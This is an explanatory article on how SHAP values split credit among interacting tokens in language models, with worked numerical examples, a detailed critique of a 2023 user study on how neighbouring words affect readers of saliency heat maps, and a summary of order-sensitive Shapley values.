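# Interdependence of SHAP values across correlated tokens, and how it can reverse apparent left and right effects

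## What a SHAP value for a token measures

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a share of that output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a common framework for six earlier methods. When the input is text, the parts are tokens, which are the words or fragments of words that a language model splits the text into. People usually see the shares as a heat map, with each word coloured by its score, and they tend to read a strongly coloured word as one that matters a good deal by itself.

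A token's SHAP value averages the token's contribution alongside various subsets of the other tokens. The score of one word can therefore depend on the word next to it, so in general it does not measure the effect of that word alone.

The averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players produce and divide a payoff. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up on a given day. If you know the profit for every possible group of employees, you can calculate how much each person adds to each group. A person's Shapley value is a weighted average of those additions. In SHAP, the input features (here, tokens) replace the employees, and the model's output replaces the profit.

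### Turning a text model into a game

Chen and colleagues point out that a model is not yet a game of this kind, because a game must have a payoff for every subset of players and a model normally runs on complete inputs. We therefore have to choose a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are present. This is the ordinary output when S contains every token and the baseline when all tokens are hidden. For any other subset, the software deletes the absent tokens or replaces them with placeholders, then runs the model on the masked text.

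*Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a demonstration in the documentation of the Python package shapiq, uses a small example, the sentence "I really loved this amazing film". Each of the six words is a player, so there are 64 possible subsets. The payoff of a subset is the model's sentiment score when the other words are masked. The program shifts the scores so that the fully masked sentence scores 0.

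In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. For instance, a marginal value function fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, while a conditional one fills them in from their distribution given the present ones.

Each SHAP value is specific to one text, one output number and one value function. For a sentiment classifier, the output number might be the score for "positive". For a chatbot, which produces text one token at a time, Christoph Molnar suggests in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* using the log-probability of one particular next token. He uses the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which becomes eight tokens ("Krusty" breaks into "Kr" and "usty"), and explains why "No" is a likely start to the answer. An answer of six tokens would need 48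 scores, one for each pairing of an input token with an output token.

### The formula and its axioms

With those fixed, the SHAP value of token i in a text N of n tokens is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket holds the marginal contribution of token i to the set S, which is the change in output when i joins the tokens in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the tokens of S come before i. The SHAP value is therefore the average change in output when token i is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the tokens one by one from a fully masked text. The order affects only when each token is revealed. As Molnar stresses in *Shapley Values*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, each feature keeps its own place in the input, so the model never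 receives "York New".

The number of subsets doubles with each extra token and passes a million at twenty tokens. Software therefore samples subsets or takes shortcuts, and most published SHAP values are estimates.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all tokens add up to the output for the full text minus the baseline output.
- Symmetry: two tokens that contribute equally to every subset of the others get the same value.
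- Dummy: a token that changes nothing, whichever subset it joins, gets zero.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, a token's value is the sum of its values in the two separate games.

(Shapley's own list had three entries. The first of them, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives it, covers both efficiency and the dummy condition.)

Lundberg and Lee proved a parallel result for explanations that add up a constant and one score for each feature present. Among these, only the Shapley values satisfy three properties. The explanation must match the model's output on the full input, features missing from the input must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same regardless of the other inputs. Neither list of properties requires a token to contribute the same amount in every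 context.

### "New York" worked through

Take a classifier that scores how strongly a text points to a certain city, and a text of just two tokens, "New York". Let the outputs be these (the numbers are invented):

v(none) = 0, v(New) = 0.1, v(York) = 0.5, v(both) = 0.9.

The tokens can be revealed in two orders. If "New" comes first, it moves the output from 0 to 0.1, and "York" then adds 0.8 to bring it to 0.9. If "York" comes first, it moves the output from 0 to 0.5, and "New" adds the remaining 0.4. The SHAP value of "New" is the average of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.25. For "York" it is the average of 0.8 and 0.5, which is 0.65.

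The two values sum to 0.9, as the efficiency property requires. In any single order, the steps go from the baseline to the full output, so they add up to the difference between the two (0.1 + 0.8 in one order, 0.5 + 0.4 in the other). Averaging over orders doesn't change that total.

The same check works on real output. The documentation page for SHAP's *text plot* includes an explanation of a sentiment model's output for a film review. On the log-odds scale, the baseline is −2.171 and the output for the full review is 3.633, a difference of 5.804. The positive scores sum to 12.154 and the negative ones to −6.349, for a total of 5.805, which matches the difference up to rounding. The word "But" has the highest score in the review, 2.49, ahead of "lovable" and "impressive". "But" expresses no praise by itself, so its high score is probably due in part to its position, right after a complaint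 that many of the jokes fall flat and right before the reviewer calls the film lovable.

Efficiency can fail when the model's output is random. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, note that each intermediate subset enters the sum of SHAP values once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If a language model samples a fresh answer each time, the two results may not cancel. Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it ensures that they do.

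One token can gain SHAP value at another's expense, but only in a model where the contribution of one varies with the presence of the other. If "York" alone gave 0.7 in the example and the other three outputs stayed the same, "New" would get the average of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15, and "York" would get 0.75. "New" would lose 0.10 to "York", even though the outputs for "New" alone and for the phrase had not changed. Efficiency fixes the total for a given text and model, but it does not produce this trade-off by itself. In a model that simply adds 0.1 for "New" and 0.5 for "York", raising the second number to 0.7 raises the total as well, and "New" keeps its 0.1.

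### What a reader may take the score to mean

Someone who sees 0.25 on "New" could interpret it as one of several quantities. One is the effect of adding the token alone to an empty text, which is 0.1. Another is the leave-one-out effect, the change in output when one token is removed and all the others stay, which is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) treat both of these and the Shapley value as legitimate summaries of the same value function, and show that existing explanation methods use each of them.

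| | Added alone | Leave-one-out effect | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| "York" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Only the last column adds up to the output, which is the reason for averaging. In their lecture slides *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider a game that pays 1 if every player takes part and 0 otherwise. Each player's leave-one-out contribution is 1, but there is only 1 to share among them. Naudot and colleagues make the same point with a two-feature prompt, where the leave-one-out effects sum to 2 although the output has risen by only 1.

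With two tokens, a token's SHAP value lies exactly halfway between the effect of adding the token alone and the effect of removing it from the full text (the leave-one-out effect). In longer texts the value depends less on either effect, because the formula gives each a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. In a twenty-token sentence, the two together make up a tenth of the weighted average. The other nine tenths come from versions of the sentence with some of the other words missing, which few readers have in mind when they look at a heat map. Molnar warns in his chapter that the Shapley value is NOT the difference in prediction after removing a feature.

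The SHAP value of 0.25 for "New" is an average of two contributions that depend on whether "York" is present. "New" adds 0.1 in one case and 0.4 in the other, so revealing it never moves the output by 0.25 in any version of this text. The colours most readily suggest an independent effect, which is a contribution that stays the same whichever other tokens are present. If "New" had such an effect, it would add the same amount with or without "York", and its SHAP value would equal that amount.

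The additive form of the explanation makes this easy to miss. Lundberg and Lee's explanation for the example is "0, plus 0.25 if 'New' is present, plus 0.65 if 'York' is present". It matches the model's output for the empty text and the full text, but it gives 0.25 for "New" alone, where the model gives 0.1, and 0.65 for "York" alone, where the model gives 0.5. The method guarantees a match only for the empty and full texts, and the regression that Lundberg and Lee use to estimate the values gives infinite weight to those two cases alone.

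### Correlation between inputs and interaction in the model

"New" and "York" are related in two ways. They are correlated inputs, meaning that they are statistically associated across cases, since they often occur side by side in ordinary text. In the example, they also interact in the model. Their interaction is the change in output from both tokens together minus the sum of their separate changes, which is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3. Either relation can occur without the other, because correlation is a property of the texts and interaction is a property of the model.

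Suppose "salt" and "pepper" nearly always appear together in a collection of recipes, and a model adds 0.2 to its output for each. The inputs are strongly correlated, but they don't interact in the model, because "salt" adds 0.2 whether or not "pepper" is there.

Suppose a set of test sentences contains "good", "not", both words or neither, with all four combinations equally common. The two words are then uncorrelated, but a sentiment model might still have an interaction between them. If it outputs 0 for neither word, 0.6 for "good", −0.1 for "not" and −0.5 for "not good", the interaction is −1.0. The SHAP value of "good" in "not good" is the average of its effect without "not" (0.6) and its effect with "not" (−0.4), which is 0.1. This value is slightly positive even though deleting "good" would raise the output from −0.5 to −0.1.

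The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose two tokens each add 2 to the log-odds, starting from 0, so that they do not interact on that scale. In probabilities, the first token added raises the output from 0.50 to 0.88, and the second raises it only from 0.88 to 0.98, so each token's contribution depends on whether the other is present. A claim about whether two tokens interact therefore needs to specify the scale.

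Correlation between inputs can affect SHAP values even when the model has no interactions, but only through the value function. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with a conditional value function, and they note that the order in which features are revealed matters when the model is non-linear or the inputs are not independent.

### From token scores to coloured words

Language models work on tokens but readers work on words, so most heat maps have to convert token scores into word scores. SHAP's text masker hides pieces of text according to a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so a long or rare word can have several scores. These are usually added together. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) finds word boundaries from the markers that the tokenizer leaves at the start of each word, then sums the scores within each word. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt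 Safety* (2026) does the same for a classifier of unsafe prompts, then labels every word above a certain score "unsafe" and every other word "safe", which treats the score as a property of the word itself.

The alternative is to treat each whole word as one player, as *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) does, so there are no token values to sum. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) computes scores for both tokens and words, partly because medical strings such as the blood pressure reading 68/40 break into several tokens.

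Summing a word's token values can give a different result from treating whole words as players. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 only when three tokens are all present, and the first two tokens are fragments of one word while the third is a whole word. With tokens as players, each token gets 1/3, so the first word's total is 2/3. With whole words as players, each word gets 1/2, so the first word's higher total in the token calculation is due only to the tokenizer splitting it.

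SHAP's text plot shows text that raises the output in red and text that lowers it in blue. According to SHAP's reference page for the plot, the colours are scaled by the largest absolute value in the sample, so a score of 0.25 looks pale in a text that also contains a 0.65 but vivid in one where nothing scores higher. Adding a word with a larger absolute value than any other in the sentence will therefore change a token's shade, even if that token's effect is independent of the other words.

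## The user study in which neighbour effects moved from left to right

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the colour of one word in a heat map affects how important readers think a neighbouring word is. For pairs of words that form a phrase, such as "New York", they detected an influence from the left neighbour when the colours showed random scores, and from the right neighbour when the colours showed SHAP values. They tentatively attributed this change to dependence among the SHAP values.

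### Earlier experiments on reading heat maps

The same five researchers had already found that people's judgements of a word's importance depend on more than its colour. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews and asked how important one word in each sentence was to a model that judges sentiment. Each word was shaded red, with the intensity showing its saliency, or importance score. In this experiment the scores were random and differed from person to person, so they were unrelated to the words' meaning.

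The shade of the rated word had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. Ratings also increased with word length up to about eight characters, were lower in longer sentences, and rose gradually as participants worked through the 150 sentences. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings too, which suggests that participants based their ratings partly on what they themselves would have found important.

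Participants also compared shades within a sentence. A word's rank among those shades affected its rating, as well as the shade itself. One participant rated a light pink "Best" only 2 out of 7 because other words were a deeper red. The rank effect also appeared when the scores came from integrated gradients, a method that computes importance from a model's gradients. It did not appear in a German fact-checking experiment with 25 participants.

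Another participant had to rate "it" in "took care of it". They said that "it" means nothing outside the phrase, but concluded that the AI must be judging the word by itself, because the spaces between the words had no colour. Rank can't capture this difficulty, since it compares a word with the whole sentence regardless of the other words' positions. The 2023 study added the two adjacent words to the analysis and separated neighbours that belong to a phrase from those that do not.

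### What the participants saw and rated

Jacovi and colleagues took 150 sentences from Wikipedia, where names and set phrases are common. They told participants that a model was classifying each sentence as fact or non-fact. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model.

For the experiment with random scores, the researchers recruited 76 people from English-speaking countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They kept the 64 who passed three hidden attention checks. For the experiment with SHAP values they recruited 36 people, all of whom passed.

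The fact checker was bart-large-mnli, a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and the SHAP values explained its output. The largest value in the data was 0.405, so the researchers divided every value by 0.405 to use the full range of colour. A word with a SHAP value of 0.1 therefore had a saliency of about 0.25. The researchers do not name the program that computed the values or explain how they coloured negative ones.

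Besides the source of the scores, the two experiments differed in their participants, and the SHAP experiment had little more than half as many. SHAP values also depend on the word and the sentence it appears in, whereas random scores are unrelated to the text. If "York" has a high SHAP value, people may rate it highly because of its colour, or because they expect a fact checker to pay attention to place names. The statistical analysis can only partly separate these two reasons.

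Before the analysis, Jacovi and colleagues removed words of more than 20 characters and ratings with implausible completion times. They also removed ratings of the first or last word of a sentence, which has a neighbour on only one side. Their description of these steps has two oddities:

- They say that they excluded ratings completed in less than a minute, following the 2022 study. But Schuff and colleagues excluded ratings that took a minute or more, which makes better sense, because few people would spend over a minute on one word.
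- They put the losses at 1.8% and 11.7% and the number of remaining ratings at 9,489. Sixty-four people rating 150 words each would produce 9,600 ratings, and losses of that size would leave only about 8,300.

### Which neighbours count as a chunk

A chunk in this study is a pair of adjacent words with a strong relationship. A pair had to pass two tests to count as a chunk.

One test used a program called Stanza to draw each sentence's parse tree, a diagram of how its words group grammatically into phrases. The researchers moved up one level in the tree from each of the two words. If they arrived at the same point, the words formed a unit.

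The other test was statistical and required a chunk to score in the top eighth on φ² (the square of a correlation coefficient), which measures how strongly the two words tend to occur together. The researchers calculated φ² from about seven million Wikipedia sentences.

Neither test was enough by itself. Pairs such as "is a" and "has been" score highly on φ² although they are not phrases, and the grammatical test lets through loosely associated pairs such as "a retired". "Ice hockey" and "New Zealand" are among the highest-scoring pairs that also form a grammatical unit.

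### The statistical model in plain words

Ratings from 1 to 7 are ordered categories, and people may not see the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 5 to 6. Jacovi and colleagues therefore used an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, as the 2022 study did.

"Ordinal generalized" means the model places each rating on a continuous, hidden scale of perceived importance and estimates the cut points between adjacent ratings. In Schuff and colleagues' English experiment, a hidden score between 3.29 and 5.15 corresponded to a rating of 4, and one between 5.15 and 7.10 to a rating of 5.

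"Additive" means the hidden score is a sum of separate curves, one for each influence. The data determine the shape of each curve, but the fitting procedure penalises complexity, so a curve stays straight, or even flat, unless a bend improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

"Mixed" means that the model also adjusts for each participant and each sentence. Some people give high ratings to everything, and some react more strongly to colour than others. Without these adjustments, one participant's high ratings could be mistaken for an effect of the words.

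In simplified form, the model for a rated word is

$$\text{hidden score} = f(s) + g_{\text{left}}(d_{\text{left}}, s) + g_{\text{right}}(d_{\text{right}}, s) + \text{controls} + \text{participant and sentence adjustments}$$

Here s is the saliency of the rated word, and d is the difference between a neighbour's saliency and s. The function f describes how the rated word's own colour affects its rating. Each g depends on both d and s, so it is a surface, and its height at each point is how much the neighbour raises or lowers the hidden score.

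There are four such surfaces because, on each side, g has one version for neighbours in the same chunk as the rated word and another for neighbours outside that chunk. Each rating uses two of them. For "York" in "in New York since", the model uses the left chunk surface for "New" and the right non-chunk surface for "since".

The model controls for the influences from the 2022 study, such as word length, sentence length and saliency rank, so a neighbour surface should pick up only what these cannot explain. The researchers left out interactions between these influences because including them made the model unstable.

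### Results

The p value for each neighbour term is the probability of a pattern at least as strong as the observed one if the neighbour had no influence, meaning that the term's true surface was flat. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The effective degrees of freedom (edf) measure how complex the fitted surface is, and an edf of 0.00 means the fitting procedure has flattened the surface completely.

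| Neighbour | Random scores: edf | Random scores: p | SHAP values: edf | SHAP values: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, in a chunk | 2.24 | 0.038 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Right, in a chunk | 0.00 | 0.578 | 3.24 | 0.01 |
| Left, not in a chunk | 3.12 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Right, not in a chunk | 2.43 | 0.049 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Jacovi and colleagues read the directions of the effects off plots of the surfaces, because a p value does not give direction. They describe two patterns, assimilation and contrast, with names borrowed from psychology. In assimilation, a word's perceived importance moves towards its neighbour's saliency, so a darker neighbour makes the word seem more important. Contrast is the reverse, so a darker neighbour makes the word seem less important.

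With random scores, they found assimilation from left neighbours in a chunk when the rated word had a moderate saliency (between 0.25 and 0.75). Neighbours outside a chunk produced contrast on both sides. For example, in the phrase "in New York since", a darker "New" would raise the rating of a moderately coloured "York", while a darker "since" would lower it. The colour of "York" would have no detectable effect on the rating of "New".

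With SHAP values, only right neighbours in a chunk had a significant effect. The effect was assimilation when the rated word had low saliency and contrast when it had medium saliency, so a darker "York" would raise the rating of a pale "New" but lower the rating of a medium-red "New". The colour of "New" would have no detectable effect on the rating of "York".

Jacovi and colleagues' plots also give a rough idea of the size of the effects. With random scores, the left chunk surface runs from about 4.5 to 5.5 on the hidden scale. If the cut points resemble those of the 2022 study, that is about half a step on the seven-point scale. The left chunk's effect is at most this large, because part of the range comes from the rated word's own saliency. The right chunk surface varies by less than 0.001. With SHAP values, the right chunk surface runs from about 2 to 4.5, and both left surfaces vary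 by less than 0.001. The researchers fitted a separate hidden scale in each experiment, so the wider range with SHAP values does not establish a stronger effect.

The rated word's own colour mattered much more than its neighbours'. No neighbour term had an F statistic, which is larger when the evidence for an effect is stronger, above 1.50. For the word's own saliency, the F statistic was 580.89 with random scores and 18.85 with SHAP values. This drop could come from the smaller sample, the different spread of the SHAP values, or people relying less on colour. Saliency rank had a significant effect with SHAP values (p = 0.002) but not with random scores (p = 0.115).

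### What moved from left to right

The reversal is limited to the side on which the researchers detected an effect within a chunk. When the scores were random, the colour of the first word in a two-word phrase influenced ratings of the second. When the scores were SHAP values, the colour of the second word influenced ratings of the first.

The left chunk surface had a detectable shape in one experiment and was flat in the other, and the right chunk surface changed the opposite way. The left surface did not turn from assimilation into contrast, and a surface has no single coefficient that could change sign.

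Both experiments also use a human judgement as the outcome. The study did not measure whether "New" raises or lowers the fact checker's output, so it gives no evidence that a word's effect on a model reverses when SHAP values replace random scores.

Left and right neighbours outside a chunk both had a significant effect with random scores, and neither did with SHAP values, so the effect did not move from one side to the other. On the right, the p-value differed only slightly, at 0.049 with random scores and 0.06 with SHAP values.

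Jacovi and colleagues compared left and right directly within each experiment and found regions where the two chunk surfaces differed significantly. They did not directly test whether these effects differed between the experiments, which would require a single model of all the ratings with a term for whether the scores were random or SHAP values. A significant result in one experiment and a non-significant result in the other do not establish a significant difference between them, particularly when one sample is much smaller.

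The left chunk result is also fragile. Its p value rose from 0.038 to 0.082 when the researchers replaced φ² with "MI-like", another measure of how strongly words go together, and fell to 0.015 when they kept φ² but lowered the threshold to 25%. They chose φ² and the 87.5% threshold partly because no other combination explained the ratings better, and choosing this way tends to produce smaller p values. With four neighbour terms in each experiment, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p value below 0.0125. The left chunk result would then fail, and the right chunk result with SHAP values, which the researchers round to 0.01, would be close to the limit.

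They report these checks of other measures and thresholds only for the random scores. The SHAP result, which is half of the reversal, therefore depends on one definition of a chunk and 36 participants.

### The proposed explanations

Jacovi and colleagues discuss the cause in only one sentence. They hypothesise that the change "can be attributed to the inter-dependencies of SHAP values" and refer to two plots in the appendix.

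The two plots, one for the random scores and one for the SHAP values, show the saliency of the rated word against that of its right neighbour. The researchers use them to show that only the random scores are uniformly distributed.

This falls well short of testing the hypothesis, because two scores can have an uneven joint distribution without depending on each other. Suppose most words in a text score near 0, a few score high, and a word's score has no relation to its neighbour's. The points would still cluster in the corner where both scores are low. To show dependence, the researchers would have to compare the right neighbour's scores for different values of the rated word's score, or at least report a correlation, and they do neither.

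The plots also lack most of the evidence needed to test the hypothesis. They leave out left neighbours, so they cannot show that dependence differs on the right. They do not separate chunks from other pairs, although only the chunk effects changed sides. They contain no ratings, so they cannot link the distribution of scores to what people thought.

The hypothesis does not specify the kind of dependence. It could be coupling, in which computing one token's SHAP value involves the other token, as in the worked example of "New York". It could also be correlation between the scores of neighbouring words across many sentences, which can arise even if neither word affects the other's score. The plots could at most help test for correlation.

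Jacovi and colleagues draw on psychological research to explain assimilation and contrast in general. Jens Förster, Nira Liberman and Stefanie Kuschel found in 2008 that attention to something's overall structure leads to assimilation, while attention to its details leads to contrast. A phrase might encourage readers to take in both words as a whole, so that the colour of one "leaks" into the other. An unrelated neighbour might encourage them to look at each word separately.

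This account fits the left neighbours in the random-score experiment well. It fits the SHAP experiment less well, because there both patterns occurred within chunks. To fit the account, readers would have to take in a phrase as a whole when the rated word is pale and look at its parts when the rated word is medium red, and the study provides no independent evidence that they do.

Reading direction alone can't explain why the effect changed sides, because participants read English from left to right in both experiments. It may still contribute to the difference between left and right, as Jacovi and colleagues also suggest. But the change must come from something that differed between the experiments, such as the scores or the participants, or from chance.

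### Errors in a results table, and later work

The appendix table for the SHAP experiment contains at least one copying error. Its row for differences in how strongly participants react to colour has the same figures as the corresponding row in the random-score table: 62.11 effective degrees of freedom, 64 reference degrees of freedom and an F statistic of 16,760.88. The reference degrees of freedom in this row should equal the number of participants, which was 64 with random scores but 36 with SHAP values.

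The correct figures may be in the same table under the wrong name. The row for a word's grammatical role gives 34.59, 36 and 8,468.22, which look like figures for 36 participants. In the random-score table, grammatical role has 35 degrees of freedom and an F statistic of only 2.92. If the rows were mixed up, the SHAP table has no result for grammatical role, although the paper's text lists it among the earlier effects that reappeared with SHAP values. The text also lists capitalization, but the table gives it a p value of 0.71.

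The four neighbour rows differ between the two tables and agree with the text, so these errors do not directly undermine the shift in neighbour effects from left to right. Still, they are a good reason to recompute the SHAP table from the raw ratings before relying on it.

Schuff, who co-wrote the study, gives the main later treatment of it in a 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*. The dissertation uses the same data, repeats the hypothesis about SHAP values almost word for word, and reprints the SHAP table with the repeated row. In discussing the heat-map studies, Schuff treats neighbour effects as established for this setting and recommends bar charts as one alternative to colour. Bar charts were tested in the earlier work with integrated gradients, where they removed the effect of word length but not that of saliency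 rank. That test had no terms for neighbouring words, so it does not show whether bar charts would remove neighbour effects.

Few other researchers seem to have taken up the result. An undated entry in Bar-Ilan University's research catalogue lists four Scopus citations for the paper by Jacovi and colleagues. The researchers describe the study as a proof of existence for one setting, with English text, English-speaking crowdworkers and coloured words. They released the ratings and analysis code, so anyone could fit both experiments in one model and test directly whether the chunk effects differ between random scores and SHAP values.

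## Tokens that act together share credit

Coupling is one kind of dependence that might explain the user study's results. It occurs whenever two tokens interact in the model, even if the words are uncorrelated. How often the words appear together in other texts matters only if the value function fills in hidden tokens by guessing them from the visible ones.

### How two tokens split an interaction

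Take a text of two tokens, i and j, whose fully masked version scores 0. Token i joins first in one order and second in the other, so its SHAP value is

$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[v(i,j) - v(j)\bigr]$$

The interaction is I = v(i,j) − v(i) − v(j), so the second bracket equals v(i) + I. Substituting this gives

$$\phi_i = v(i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I$$

A token's SHAP value is therefore its own effect, which is what it adds to an empty text, plus half of the interaction. In the "New York" example, the own effects were 0.1 and 0.5 and the interaction was 0.3, so the values are 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 and 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, as before.

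"York" alone has five times the effect of "New" alone, but SHAP splits their interaction equally between them. SHAP credits the whole interaction to whichever token is added second, and each token is added second in half of the orders.

### Larger groups

Some changes in output appear only when three or more tokens are present. Game theorists call the extra output of a group its Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. It is the output for the group minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

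$$w(T) = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} w(R)$$

For a single token the dividend is its own effect, and for a pair it is the interaction. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) restates Harsanyi's result of 1963 that the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{w(T)}{|T|}$$

To prove this, we treat each dividend as a separate game. The additivity axiom allows this because the output for any set of tokens is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it. The game for a group T has value w(T) when every member of T is present and zero otherwise. If we reveal the tokens one by one, the last member of T to appear gets the whole w(T). Each member comes last in 1/|T| of the orders, so each gets w(T)/|T| on average.

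A token's SHAP value is thus its own effect, plus half of its interaction with each of the other tokens, plus a third of each three-token dividend that includes it, and so on. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) gives the same formula for neural networks. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) derives it for scores that divide up a model's accuracy instead of a single output.

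Adding "Times" to "New York" can create a three-token dividend. The text now names a newspaper, so suppose the classifier's score for the city drops from 0.9 to 0.3, and that "Times" has no effect by itself or next to only one of the other words. The dividend of the three tokens together is then 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, and each token gets −0.2 of it. The SHAP value of "New" falls from 0.25 to 0.05, that of "York" from 0.65 to 0.45, and that of "Times" is −0.2.

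The model's outputs for "New", "York" and "New York" are the same as before. The scores of "New" and "York" have fallen only because a third word now cancels part of their joint effect. Deleting "Times" would raise the output by 0.6, three times the size of its score.

Equal division is only one way to share the dividends. *Beyond Shapley Values* describes a family of rules, called the Harsanyi set, that split each dividend using any non-negative weights that add up to one. They all satisfy efficiency. For example, a rule that gave the whole interaction to the later word would score "New" at 0.1 and "York" at 0.8. SHAP splits the interaction equally, so the formula has no built-in preference for a left or a right neighbour.

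### Three models with identical scores

A token's SHAP value combines its own effect with a share of its interactions with other tokens, so quite different models can produce the same scores. The three models below each output 0 for an empty text and 1 for a text of two tokens.

| Model | One token alone | Both tokens | Interaction | SHAP values | Leave-one-out effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
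| Additive | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both tokens needed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Either token enough | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The additive model might give half a point each for "funny" and "moving" in a film review. A model that needs both tokens might detect mentions of Hong Kong, since neither "Hong" nor "Kong" names the city alone. A model that needs only one of two tokens might flag a review as hostile if it contains "awful" or "dreadful".

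A heat map would look the same for all three models, even though deleting one word from these texts would halve the additive model's output, reduce the Hong Kong detector's output to zero, and leave the hostility detector's output unchanged.

These three cases follow a general rule. If the model outputs c for either token alone, each token's SHAP value is the average of c and 1 − c, which is always 0.5. Every value of c therefore gives a different model with the same two SHAP values. One more number, such as the output for either token alone, would distinguish these models, but an ordinary heat map doesn't include it.

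*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) raises the same objection to single-token scores in general. A token's high score doesn't show whether it comes from the token alone or from an interaction with its neighbours.

### Negation and changes of sign

An interaction can also reverse the sign of a token's SHAP value. In the earlier "not good" example, "not" had an effect of −0.1 on its own, "good" had an effect of 0.6 on its own, and their interaction was −1.0. Suppose the same model scores "bad" at −0.6 and "not bad" at 0.3.

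| Phrase | Own effect of "not" | Own effect of adjective | Output for phrase | Interaction | SHAP value of "not" | SHAP value of adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

"Not" by itself has the same effect in both phrases, but its score is strongly negative beside "good" and clearly positive beside "bad". Someone who saw only the second heat map might conclude that the model counts "not" as a positive word.

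The adjectives' SHAP values here barely keep the same sign as the adjectives' own effects. If the model scored "not good" at −0.9, the interaction would be −1.4 and the SHAP value of "good" would fall to −0.1. The sign of that value would then depend on whether "not" stands next to "good", even though the model's score for "good" alone would be unchanged.

### Presence and word order

In real sentences, negation depends on where "not" stands as well as on whether it occurs. Ordinary SHAP values cannot separate the two, since the method hides and reveals words but never moves them. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, therefore give each word two players, one for its occurrence and one for its position. A sentence of n words becomes a game with 2n players. When a position player is absent, the program shuffles that word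 among the places whose position players are also absent. (A second version of the method also lets the remaining words shift along the sentence, as long as they keep their order relative to each other.)

They first tried the method on small models whose rules they knew. They trained the models on sequences of eight symbols, using three different tasks:

- detecting whether a sequence begins with two identical symbols
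- detecting two identical symbols side by side anywhere in the sequence
- detecting any repeated symbol

Lu and Datta then explained the trained models' outputs for 1,000 sequences that begin with a repeated symbol, such as 11234567. As in the three games, ordinary Shapley values were the same for all three kinds of model. The first two symbols shared the credit equally and the other six got none. The position players got credit in the first two tasks but not in the third, where order doesn't matter.

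Lu and Datta found something similar in versions of BERT, Google's language model, that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The original version tended to answer yes when the two sentences shared the same words, even for "The doctors visited the lawyers" and "The lawyers visited the doctors". Other researchers had retrained it in two ways to correct this. Ordinary Shapley values looked the same for both retrained models, so both seemed to have overcome the problem. But the order-sensitive values differed, and only one of the models gave more weight to word order than the original had.

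To check this, Lu and Datta tested the models on pairs of identical sentences, where the answer is always yes. The model that had learned more about order was right 94% of the time, but the other was right only 64%, so it had mostly become more reluctant to say yes to sentences with the same words.

Lu and Datta compared four sentiment models on "not good" and "not bad". In their example sentences, position mattered a good deal for "not bad" in every model. It mattered less for "not good", and hardly at all in BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Their explanation is that "not" is itself slightly negative, so a model can get "not good" right by adding up the words, but it has to learn that "not" reverses what follows to get "not bad" right.

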